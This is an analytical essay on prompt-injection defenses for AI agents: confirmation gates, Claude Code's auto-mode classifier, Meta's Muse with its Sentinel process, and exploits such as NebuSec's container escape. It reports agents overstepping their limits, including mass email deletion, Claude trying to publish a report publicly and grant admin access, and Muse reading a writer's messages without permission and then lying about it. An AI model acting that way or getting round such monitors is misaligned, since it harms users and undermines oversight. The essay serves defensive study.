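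An agent's reach and autonomy are easy to separate when its work can stay in one place, as with summarizing mail or fixing code, but much harder when the work is meant to affect something outside. To book a suitable flight, for example, an assistant needs to contact the airline, use the traveler's private details and read current information from the web. Removing any of these would spoil the service, so Meta's travel assistant keeps all three and has a person confirm the booking.

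## Human approval in Claude Code and the classifier that replaced it

A *confirmation gate* is a point at which an agent must wait for a person to approve an action, such as the travel assistant's flight booking. Of the defenses against prompt injection, it is the closest to tool AI, because a person decides whether to carry out what the model proposes. It is also easy to add to an existing agent, since the model and its tools can stay as they are.

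An approval prompt stops an attack only if the user refuses the harmful action. The best evidence on how often people refuse comes from Claude Code, which used to require users to approve almost every step that could do damage. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced users with a classifier as the usual reviewer and published the data behind the change.

### Permission prompts

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It shows the user the proposed action and waits for them to approve or refuse it.

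According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably routine, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. When Claude Code instead presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

Many users also try to avoid the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, a share growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules approve anything run with a programming language such as Python, which is almost the same as approving everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

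Users who turn off the prompts may still be watching the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks the experienced users have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may work well when an agent gradually drifts off its task, but a hijacked agent can leak a file in a single step, before anyone can interrupt.

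### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To compare people with its classifier, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

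The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers let through, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier let through. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
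| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have helped little. They refused only about 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognize.

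The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic attributes such declines to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts.

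### What a test environment can show

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers do, because the code wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing if a command had damaged the test environment. Some may have assumed that the vendor wouldn't let anything dangerous run. People probably refuse commands more often on their own computers, where a bad one could destroy months of work.

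In other ways, the testers had an easier task than the victim of a real attack. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a malicious command look like part of the job.

Differences between testers may also explain part of the gap between short and long sessions. Testers who approve everything without reading it probably get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

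Even so, these doubts can't easily explain such a large gap between people and the classifier. If developers refused four times as often on their own projects as the testers did, they would still catch only 54% of the dangerous commands.

The classifier also did better than manual approval in data from real sessions. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users weren't assigned a mode at random, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

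Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask can do more work. It reports that corporate users of the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. But Willison (2026), who usually distrusts defenses that rely on AI, fully accepted that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

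### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic calls the mode that uses the classifier *auto mode*. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code automatically allows most read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project, which a developer can review and undo later. The classifier checks commands, web requests and changes outside the project, unless one of the user's own rules covers them. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

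The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Like Chrome's critic, it doesn't receive the untrusted content the agent has read. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations, because a mistaken or hijacked agent might produce a persuasive case for a harmful action.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project. Some exist only on the developer's computer, while others are on a server shared with colleagues.

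1. The agent lists the branches. A separate *probe* scans the list for injected instructions before the agent reads it, and would add a warning if it found any.
2. The agent picks out the old branches on the shared server and proposes to delete them.
3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt, so it flags the command.
4. The classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so it blocks the command.
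5. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of trying to get around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the developer.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes.

Users can also lift many blocks in advance by telling Claude that an action is allowed, but the approval has to be specific. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a *force push*, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The user has to name the branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. The approval normally covers only one action. Auto mode never allows some of the most dangerous actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. For these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the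 command themselves.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch cases where Claude goes beyond its instructions or misjudges the effect of a command, with no attacker involved. In one case inside the company, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant full administrative control. The classifier blocked both actions, and it would have done the same if an injection had caused them, because it evaluates the agent's actions regardless of their cause.

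### Dangerous commands and ambiguous ones

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on a small set of real actions in which Claude had overreached, and on synthetic attempts to steal data.

| Test | Quick decision only | With the second, slower decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
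| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower decision removes nearly all the false alarms but allows more than twice as many harmful actions. A company with a lot to lose might prefer the quick decision alone, but that would block about one harmless action in twelve. There were so few overreaching actions that the true share of them that the full classifier allows could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

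In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not approved a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left open how much the agent could touch or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the ones that exceeded what the user had authorized.

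One cause was that the classifier never checks edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing files directly. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did check and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

Ji and colleagues note that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult requests. Anthropic has also improved the classifier since they published in April. Even so, the difference from the 89% in the experiment with testers shows that the classifier is good at recognizing commands that would be dangerous in almost any project. It is much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. In those cases, a user who reads the prompt has an advantage, because the classifier has to guess what they meant.

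### Tests with attackers

Anthropic also had two outside organizations attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate for ordinary use.

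Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection against complete agents, making ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, or 720 attempts per model in each mode. A successful attack would have stolen data or passwords, or committed fraud. Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar automatic reviewer called Auto-review.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with its reviewer |
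|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zeros are weak evidence of how well auto mode works. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without a reviewer, so the models alone resisted nearly every attack and left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by more than two thirds, which is better evidence that such a reviewer can help, although Codex remained the more vulnerable agent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

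Trajectory Labs had also optimized its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against auto mode. A more determined attacker might do much better, as happened with the filters that looked almost perfect until somebody adapted to them. In late August, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had defeated auto mode with Opus 5 in up to 80% of a few test runs. Willison agreed with Rehberger that agents facing possible attackers should run in a sandbox.

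Willison had already doubted that a classifier could stop an attack in which each command looks normal, such as one that relies on a malicious package. The user may want the agent to install packages, and the command to install a malicious one looks much like the command to install a safe one. Telling them apart requires information about the package that is in neither the user's request nor the command, and a person reading the approval prompt would usually lack it too.

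### The new default

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described auto mode as an optional research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, although sessions still start in Manual mode at organizations that use Anthropic's settings for health records.

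On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week. The company's published data covers only Claude Code. Good results in coding are weaker evidence for an agent that handles email, because developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can undo the disclosure once a private email has gone to the wrong person.

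Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves instead of relying on the classifier. In March, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The testers' results suggest that such people are rare, at least among those who have to answer dozens of prompts.

### Approving plans and finished work

If approving each action rarely works, a product could ask for approval less often and about something more meaningful. Plans look like the best candidate, since users reject 39% of them. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but can't edit the code until the user approves it. The plan is what Karnofsky wanted a tool to display, but here an agent then carries it out.

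But most users probably reject plans because they want a different feature or a simpler design, so the 39% doesn't show whether they would notice a harmful step. The agent also reads files before writing the plan, so an injection in those files can influence the plan. And unlike CaMeL, Claude Code doesn't hold the agent to the approved plan. Once the user approves it, the session usually continues in auto mode, and the agent can still choose a different action in response to what it reads.

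People may also defer to an agent on the decisions that a plan contains. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with an AI agent on a policy recommendation. The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. They followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Afterwards, 77% justified their choices with the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

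These analysts weren't careless in the way the testers were, because both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly for the one it favored. They might have rejected a bad option, but the result shows that a person can approve every important decision while the agent determines most of them. An injection that steered the agent's preference could therefore change the outcome without the agent proposing anything a reviewer should reject.

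The agent can also work alone, with a person reviewing the finished product. Anthropic's customers already do this. Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the proposed code in the morning. By default, the classifier stops Claude from merging a proposed change that no person has approved.

This puts the decision where a person has time to think, but people get used to reviewing finished code as well. Unlike the testers, the 400 reviewers studied in *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) were doing real work. Across 11,429 reviews of code written by agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The proposed changes hadn't become smaller, and the approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Some of the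 extra approvals may have been justified if the reviewers had learned to trust agents that did good work, but the drop in comments suggests that they were also inspecting the code less.

Reviewing finished work also can't undo what the agent did along the way, such as leaking a password. This kind of approval therefore works only if something else, like a sandbox, limits what the agent can do before the review.

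### Asking rarely

Running Claude Code in a sandbox also reduces the number of permission prompts. InfoQ (2026) reports an 84% drop when Anthropic did this with no network access by default. A session with 60 prompts would then have about ten. Users would see only about as many prompts as the testers saw early in a session, when the testers did best, but even then the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

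Asking for approval less often should help more if each prompt is also more likely to involve a dangerous action. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier chooses which actions a person reviews. With the error rates Anthropic measured in March, it would show the person about 41 of the 10,000 actions, and each would have about a 1 in 49 chance of being dangerous. That is around 200 times the chance when a person reviews every action, but 98% of the prompts would still be false alarms. The person would also never see the 17% of dangerous actions that the classifier missed.

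The prompts that return after repeated blocks are of this kind, and the user has another reason to read them carefully, because the classifier has already flagged several actions as dangerous. Anthropic's experiment didn't test how well people answer such prompts, since its testers saw the dangerous command in the middle of a routine series, where they were probably least likely to notice it.

An agent could also decide for itself when to ask, but current models do this unreliably. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios about actions such as deleting a file, either permanently or by moving it to the trash. The models often said the agent should check with the user when they only judged a proposed action, but every model asked less often when it had to do the same tasks itself. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Auto mode may make this worse, since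 it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask.

The same models followed explicit rules with at least 97% accuracy. A rule such as "always ask before deleting anything permanently" is therefore likely to work better than an instruction to use good judgment. Having ordinary software apply the rule is safer still. Claude Code lets users write rules that always trigger an approval prompt, even in auto mode. But these rules match a command as the agent wrote it, so a rule that covers one command may miss another with the same effect.

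The person approving an action also has to be alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, watching for signs of fatigue, and giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. A company could do this for a few important decisions a day, such as payments to new recipients or changes to a live database, but not for every command that a coding agent runs. Most individual users have no colleague to ask, and they benefit most from a quick approval because they are waiting for the agent to finish.

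## OpenClaw and Muse: personal agents with broad access

Companies build personal agents for individuals who connect an inbox, a calendar and a way to pay, and nobody else checks what the agent does. If prompt injection were going to drive people back to tool-like AI, these users should have switched first, because a stranger's email can do more damage to them than to almost anyone else.

### OpenClaw

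OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, first as Clawdbot and then as Moltbot. Users give it instructions through a messaging app of their choice, and it writes and runs code to carry them out. Once a user connects an inbox, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

Willison reported in early 2026 that the project, then two months old, had over 114,000 stars on GitHub. He found its adoption incredible, especially because it was awkward to set up. A star is a bookmark, so the figure is a better measure of interest among programmers than of use.

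OpenClaw's best-known failure, which involved no attacker, happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. As Song and White describe in *Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI*, Yue had an OpenClaw agent manage her inbox and told it to "confirm before acting". As the agent worked through her mail, its context filled up, and the software dropped her instruction when it condensed the older text. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails within minutes, while she sent it stop commands from her phone.

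Yue wanted a confirmation gate, but all she had was a sentence in the prompt, which the agent could lose.

AI Village's *Agents Are Powertools* compares OpenClaw to a table saw in the hands of a beginner. Connecting a model to tools used to take some skill, which most people lacked, and OpenClaw removed much of that barrier. The essay argues that more layers of security are unlikely to help. A sandbox protects the computer but not the mailbox, and wrappers such as NemoClaw still rely on the agent to follow instructions. This is too pessimistic, because read-only access would have saved all of Yue's emails, although it would also have prevented the agent from tidying the inbox, which was the point of using it.

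Some businesses have tried to keep such agents out. The restaurant-booking service Resy warned that it would delete the accounts of people who use them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Resy was concerned about a flood of automated bookings, not injected instructions. Other developers released similar assistants, and Meta launched Muse to compete with them, seven months after an agent deleted the mail of Meta's safety director.

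### How Muse handles a stranger's email

Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, with a free version that it expects to be enough for most people. Users can connect Muse to their email, calendar, finances, health apps and smart home. It can send messages, book flights and buy things. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), it also works in the background, starts groups of subagents, builds its own tools and edits itself. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, says that he and his colleagues had used Muse since early 2026, and that giving it their inboxes and letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned".

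Meta therefore assumed that the agent might be under attack and tried to limit the damage. Each user gets a separate *virtual machine*, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. Muse runs in a *container*, a closed-off part of that machine, where Meta expects it to handle untrusted data. The user's passwords and access keys are outside the container. *Sentinel*, the process that controls what Muse may send out, is also outside it.

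Suppose the user asks Muse to summarize her three new messages, including the one with a stranger's order to forward private files.

1. Muse requests the new mail. It doesn't have the key to the mailbox, so Sentinel checks that the user has allowed Muse to read mail and adds the key as the request leaves the machine.
2. The messages arrive in the container. Separate models and classifiers inspect what goes into Muse's main model and what comes out, partly to detect injections.
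3. If they miss the order and the model obeys it, Muse asks to email the files to the stranger.
4. Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers this email. It can allow the email, block it or ask the user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists sending email among the sensitive actions that Muse checks with the user, so she should get a request for approval.
5. If she refuses, the attack fails. If she approves, the files go out.

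Muse never has the key, so the stranger can't trick it into revealing the key and then log in from another computer. But hiding the key doesn't help at step 5, when Muse uses the mailbox with the user's authority. Payments have a similar protection. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), the payment company Stripe issues a new card number for each purchase. A thief can't reuse the number, but a hijacked agent could still buy the wrong thing.

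Meta had good reason not to rely on the model alone. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledged that Muse Spark, an earlier model, was susceptible to prompt injection when working as an agent, as were many of its competitors. When Muse launched, Meta offered outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful injection affecting a single user, which suggests it expected some to succeed.

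Meta has the technical means to look inside the virtual machine, though its policies forbid it. Meta has promised a "Confidential VM" that would prevent this. It would not stop prompt injection, because the agent would still have to read the user's mail.

### Muse and Meta's own rule

Muse has all three properties in the Rule of Two, which Meta had published in October 2025, so under that rule it needs supervision.

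| Property | In Muse | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Processes untrustworthy inputs | Mail, web pages and documents | Training and classifiers, which can miss attacks |
| Accesses private data or sensitive systems | Whatever the user connects | Hidden keys, and separate permissions for reading and writing |
| Changes state or communicates externally | Emails, bookings, purchases and more | Sentinel, with the user's approval for sensitive actions |

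Muse uses the rule's human-approval exception for emails and purchases. It closely resembles the travel assistant in Meta's examples but has access to much more of its user's life.

Other actions are harder to reconcile with the rule. Sentinel allows lower-risk actions that the user has already authorized, and one authorization can cover a single transaction or everything within a service for a set period. Permission to pay one hotel a fixed amount is almost the same as approving the payment. But if the user gives Muse permission to edit a shared calendar for a month and a stranger hijacks Muse in the third week, the permission also covers the stranger's edits, and the user never sees a request to approve them.

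The rule allows "another reliable check" in place of a person. Sentinel can reliably confirm that an action is of a permitted kind, but not that the user wanted it. OpenAI's invoice agent example has the same gap. Meta also calls Sentinel an "agent", which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions. If so, a cleverly worded request might mislead it.

Sentinel also can't supervise changes that never leave the machine. Muse makes lasting changes when it stores memories, writes tools and edits itself, so a poisoned memory could influence it weeks later.

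Muse therefore follows the exception where a mistake is most likely to do serious harm, and departs from the rule where it acts on broad permissions or changes itself. Meta chose this compromise knowingly. Its executives told Axios they were mindful of approval fatigue, and the results from Anthropic's coding testers suggest they were right to worry. Muse's users have an advantage over those testers because they know whether they meant to email a stranger. They may find it harder to catch an unwanted booking or payment that looks like part of their request.

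### Flaws in ordinary software

Outside researchers soon found serious weaknesses in Muse, but the best-documented ones were not prompt injections.

On September 21, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app, which Meta had released four days earlier. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) explains that the app had an undocumented setting for where to send the user's dictation. Malware already running on the Mac could change this setting and capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to find the location of a linked iPhone. The attack took over the app through which the user gives orders, so it didn't have to break Sentinel or the virtual machine. Meta removed the setting within a day and began adding clearer safety warnings to Muse, as The News International's *Meta bolsters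 Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports.

*Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in October that the public could see sensitive Muse chats without any hacking skill, apparently because of Muse's sharing feature. According to *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026), the hostnames of shared chats, the part of a web address that identifies a server, revealed the chats' topics. A confirmation gate couldn't have prevented this, because the leak came from the design of the addresses, not from an action the agent chose.

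The most thorough attack came from the security company NebuSec, which published its work on November 20. Its researchers combined three flaws:

1. Muse has a built-in browser, which it uses for tasks such as turning web pages into PDFs. When Muse exported a malicious page, a flaw in the browser let the page run its own code inside the container.
2. Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests. The code could therefore send the user's chats and memories to an outside server without triggering a request for approval. It could also alter them.
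3. A flaw in Linux, the operating system, let the researchers break out of the container and take over the whole virtual machine. This gave them access to the stored keys and to Sentinel itself.

The researchers didn't reach other users' machines or the underlying server. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed all the flaws before publication, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), but Meta hasn't publicly confirmed this.

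This attack starts as a prompt injection might, when the agent opens a stranger's web page. But the page attacks the browser, so it works whether or not the model would have followed an injected instruction. Better model training would not have stopped it, and neither would a planner like CaMeL's, which never reads untrusted text, if the planner's tools included the same browser. Limiting what the container could reach would have helped more, because code running inside it can't steal anything else.

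NebuSec said that each of Muse's controls worked as designed, but that is hard to accept for Sentinel, whose purpose is to stop unapproved data from leaving. Cornelißen focuses more usefully on where Sentinel ran. It shared a virtual machine with the agent, so anyone who took over the machine also controlled Sentinel. A check on a separate machine would be harder to get around. Developers can also limit the damage by storing only keys that expire quickly and have limited permissions.

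Muse has also misbehaved without an attacker. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* describes an agent that browsed a writer's texts without consent and then lied about what it was doing. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents with access to a lot of personal data may behave in unexpected ways. Meta's newer Muse Wonder models, built for agents, could make this better or worse. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta designed them to check with users before important actions, and also to try other approaches when they run into difficulties. That persistence is useful when a booking site is down, but it is dangerous if the agent tries to get around a security limit.

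Employers also may not know that an employee is using an agent. An employee can install Muse and connect it to the company's email, and Columbus found no central view where a security team could see what the agent accesses. If the employee gives Muse an access key directly, the connection doesn't appear in tools that track only the standard way of authorizing apps.

### What incident records leave out

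None of these incidents was a prompt injection against a real user of OpenClaw or Muse, but that does not mean such attacks are rare.

As with the email assistant, a successful injection may give the user no reason to suspect anything. Muse keeps an audit trail of its actions, so a user who reads it may notice an email she didn't ask for. But someone who has taken over the whole machine, as NebuSec did, might also be able to change the trail. NebuSec didn't say in its report whether anyone had accessed users' data before Meta fixed the flaws.

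Suppose that an agent has ten million users, that injections steal data from one in 10,000 of them each year, and that one victim in a hundred notices the theft and traces it to the agent. There would be 1,000 thefts and ten reports a year. With a product only three months old, there might be two or three reports so far, and it would not be surprising if none had reached the news.

Researchers' reports are also incomplete, because researchers are more likely to publish a software flaw that a company can fix than an injection that works one time in fifty. Companies also influence what researchers look for. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed data theft by prompt injection as a known issue in Antigravity, its coding agent, so researchers couldn't earn a reward for reporting it. Meta's large rewards should have the opposite effect, although attacks reported through a private program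 don't have to be made public.

Willison had predicted that 2026 would bring a "challenger disaster" for coding agents. NASA had launched space shuttles with damaged seals several times before a seal failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986, and the earlier flights had made the damage seem acceptable. A user whose agent has safely handled a thousand emails may likewise decide the risk is acceptable, even if none of those emails contained a serious attack.

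### Ten million accounts

The figures for adoption count different things, so they can't be compared directly.

| Date | Agent | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenClaw | Over 114,000 | Stars on GitHub |
| September 21, 2026 | Muse | 2.5 million | Downloads in the first 13 days |
| October 21, 2026 | Muse | Over 10 million | Accounts set up in the US and Canada |

The download figure is an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower. The account figure comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as quoted in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Neither figure measures how many people still use Muse or how many have connected an inbox to it. Connections matter because an attacker can steal little from an account without them.

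If downloads roughly tracked accounts in the early weeks, most of the ten million nevertheless signed up after Wardle had disclosed the Mac flaw. This is uncertain because people can also use Muse on the web or through WhatsApp. The figures don't show how users reacted to the exposed chats, which made the news only a day before Zuckerberg spoke, or to NebuSec's attack a month later.

OpenAI has a similar product called Dots. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive subscriptions and extended them to the $20 plan on December 2. Users can limit a Dot's reach by choosing which accounts to connect, but a Dot with an inbox, web access and a way to pay has all three properties in Meta's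 rule.

Individual customers need the limits that OpenAI recommends to companies at least as much as companies do, because they have no security team to set them up. OpenAI's products now cover both extremes, from Lockdown Mode to Dots.

### Demand for autonomy, and the fence around it

Two explanations fit this record. Demand for agents that act on people's behalf may be so strong that security hardly affects what people adopt. Or agents may remain autonomous because developers have added safeguards, without which companies would not risk selling such agents.

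OpenClaw is the best evidence for the first. Programmers, who were better placed than most to understand the risk, adopted it within weeks. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* observes that the abilities people want from an agent are the ones that make it vulnerable. In September 2025, the Economist had already complained that the industry was responding to attacks by releasing tools with the trifecta built in. This is what Gwern's economic argument predicts.

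The second explanation better accounts for how companies build agents. Sheasha says that most of the effort on Muse went into making it operate more safely, which would be odd if neither customers nor Meta cared about security. Microsoft made a similar choice with an agent that looks after companies' cloud systems. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains that human review limited the agent's autonomy and permanent access keys increased the risk, so Microsoft moved control into the software around the model. Anthropic states the tradeoff most directly, writing that a tight perimeter "means you can relax oversight". It provides a ready-made isolated environment for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended.

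Each explanation is probably true of different people. Hardly any of Muse's users can judge whether its container is secure, and they would likely have signed up for a free assistant from Meta even if the container were weaker. Muse has such broad access because users want it. Meta, however, has to answer for what happens to ten million accounts at once, and Sentinel exists because it fears a disaster.

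But users can loosen the restrictions on a personal agent. Unlike a coding agent in a sealed environment, Muse has to send messages and spend money, so its safety depends on which actions users authorize in advance. If they grant permissions as freely as many Claude Code users did, Sentinel will approve more and more actions without their confirmation, and Meta's built-in restrictions will protect them less.
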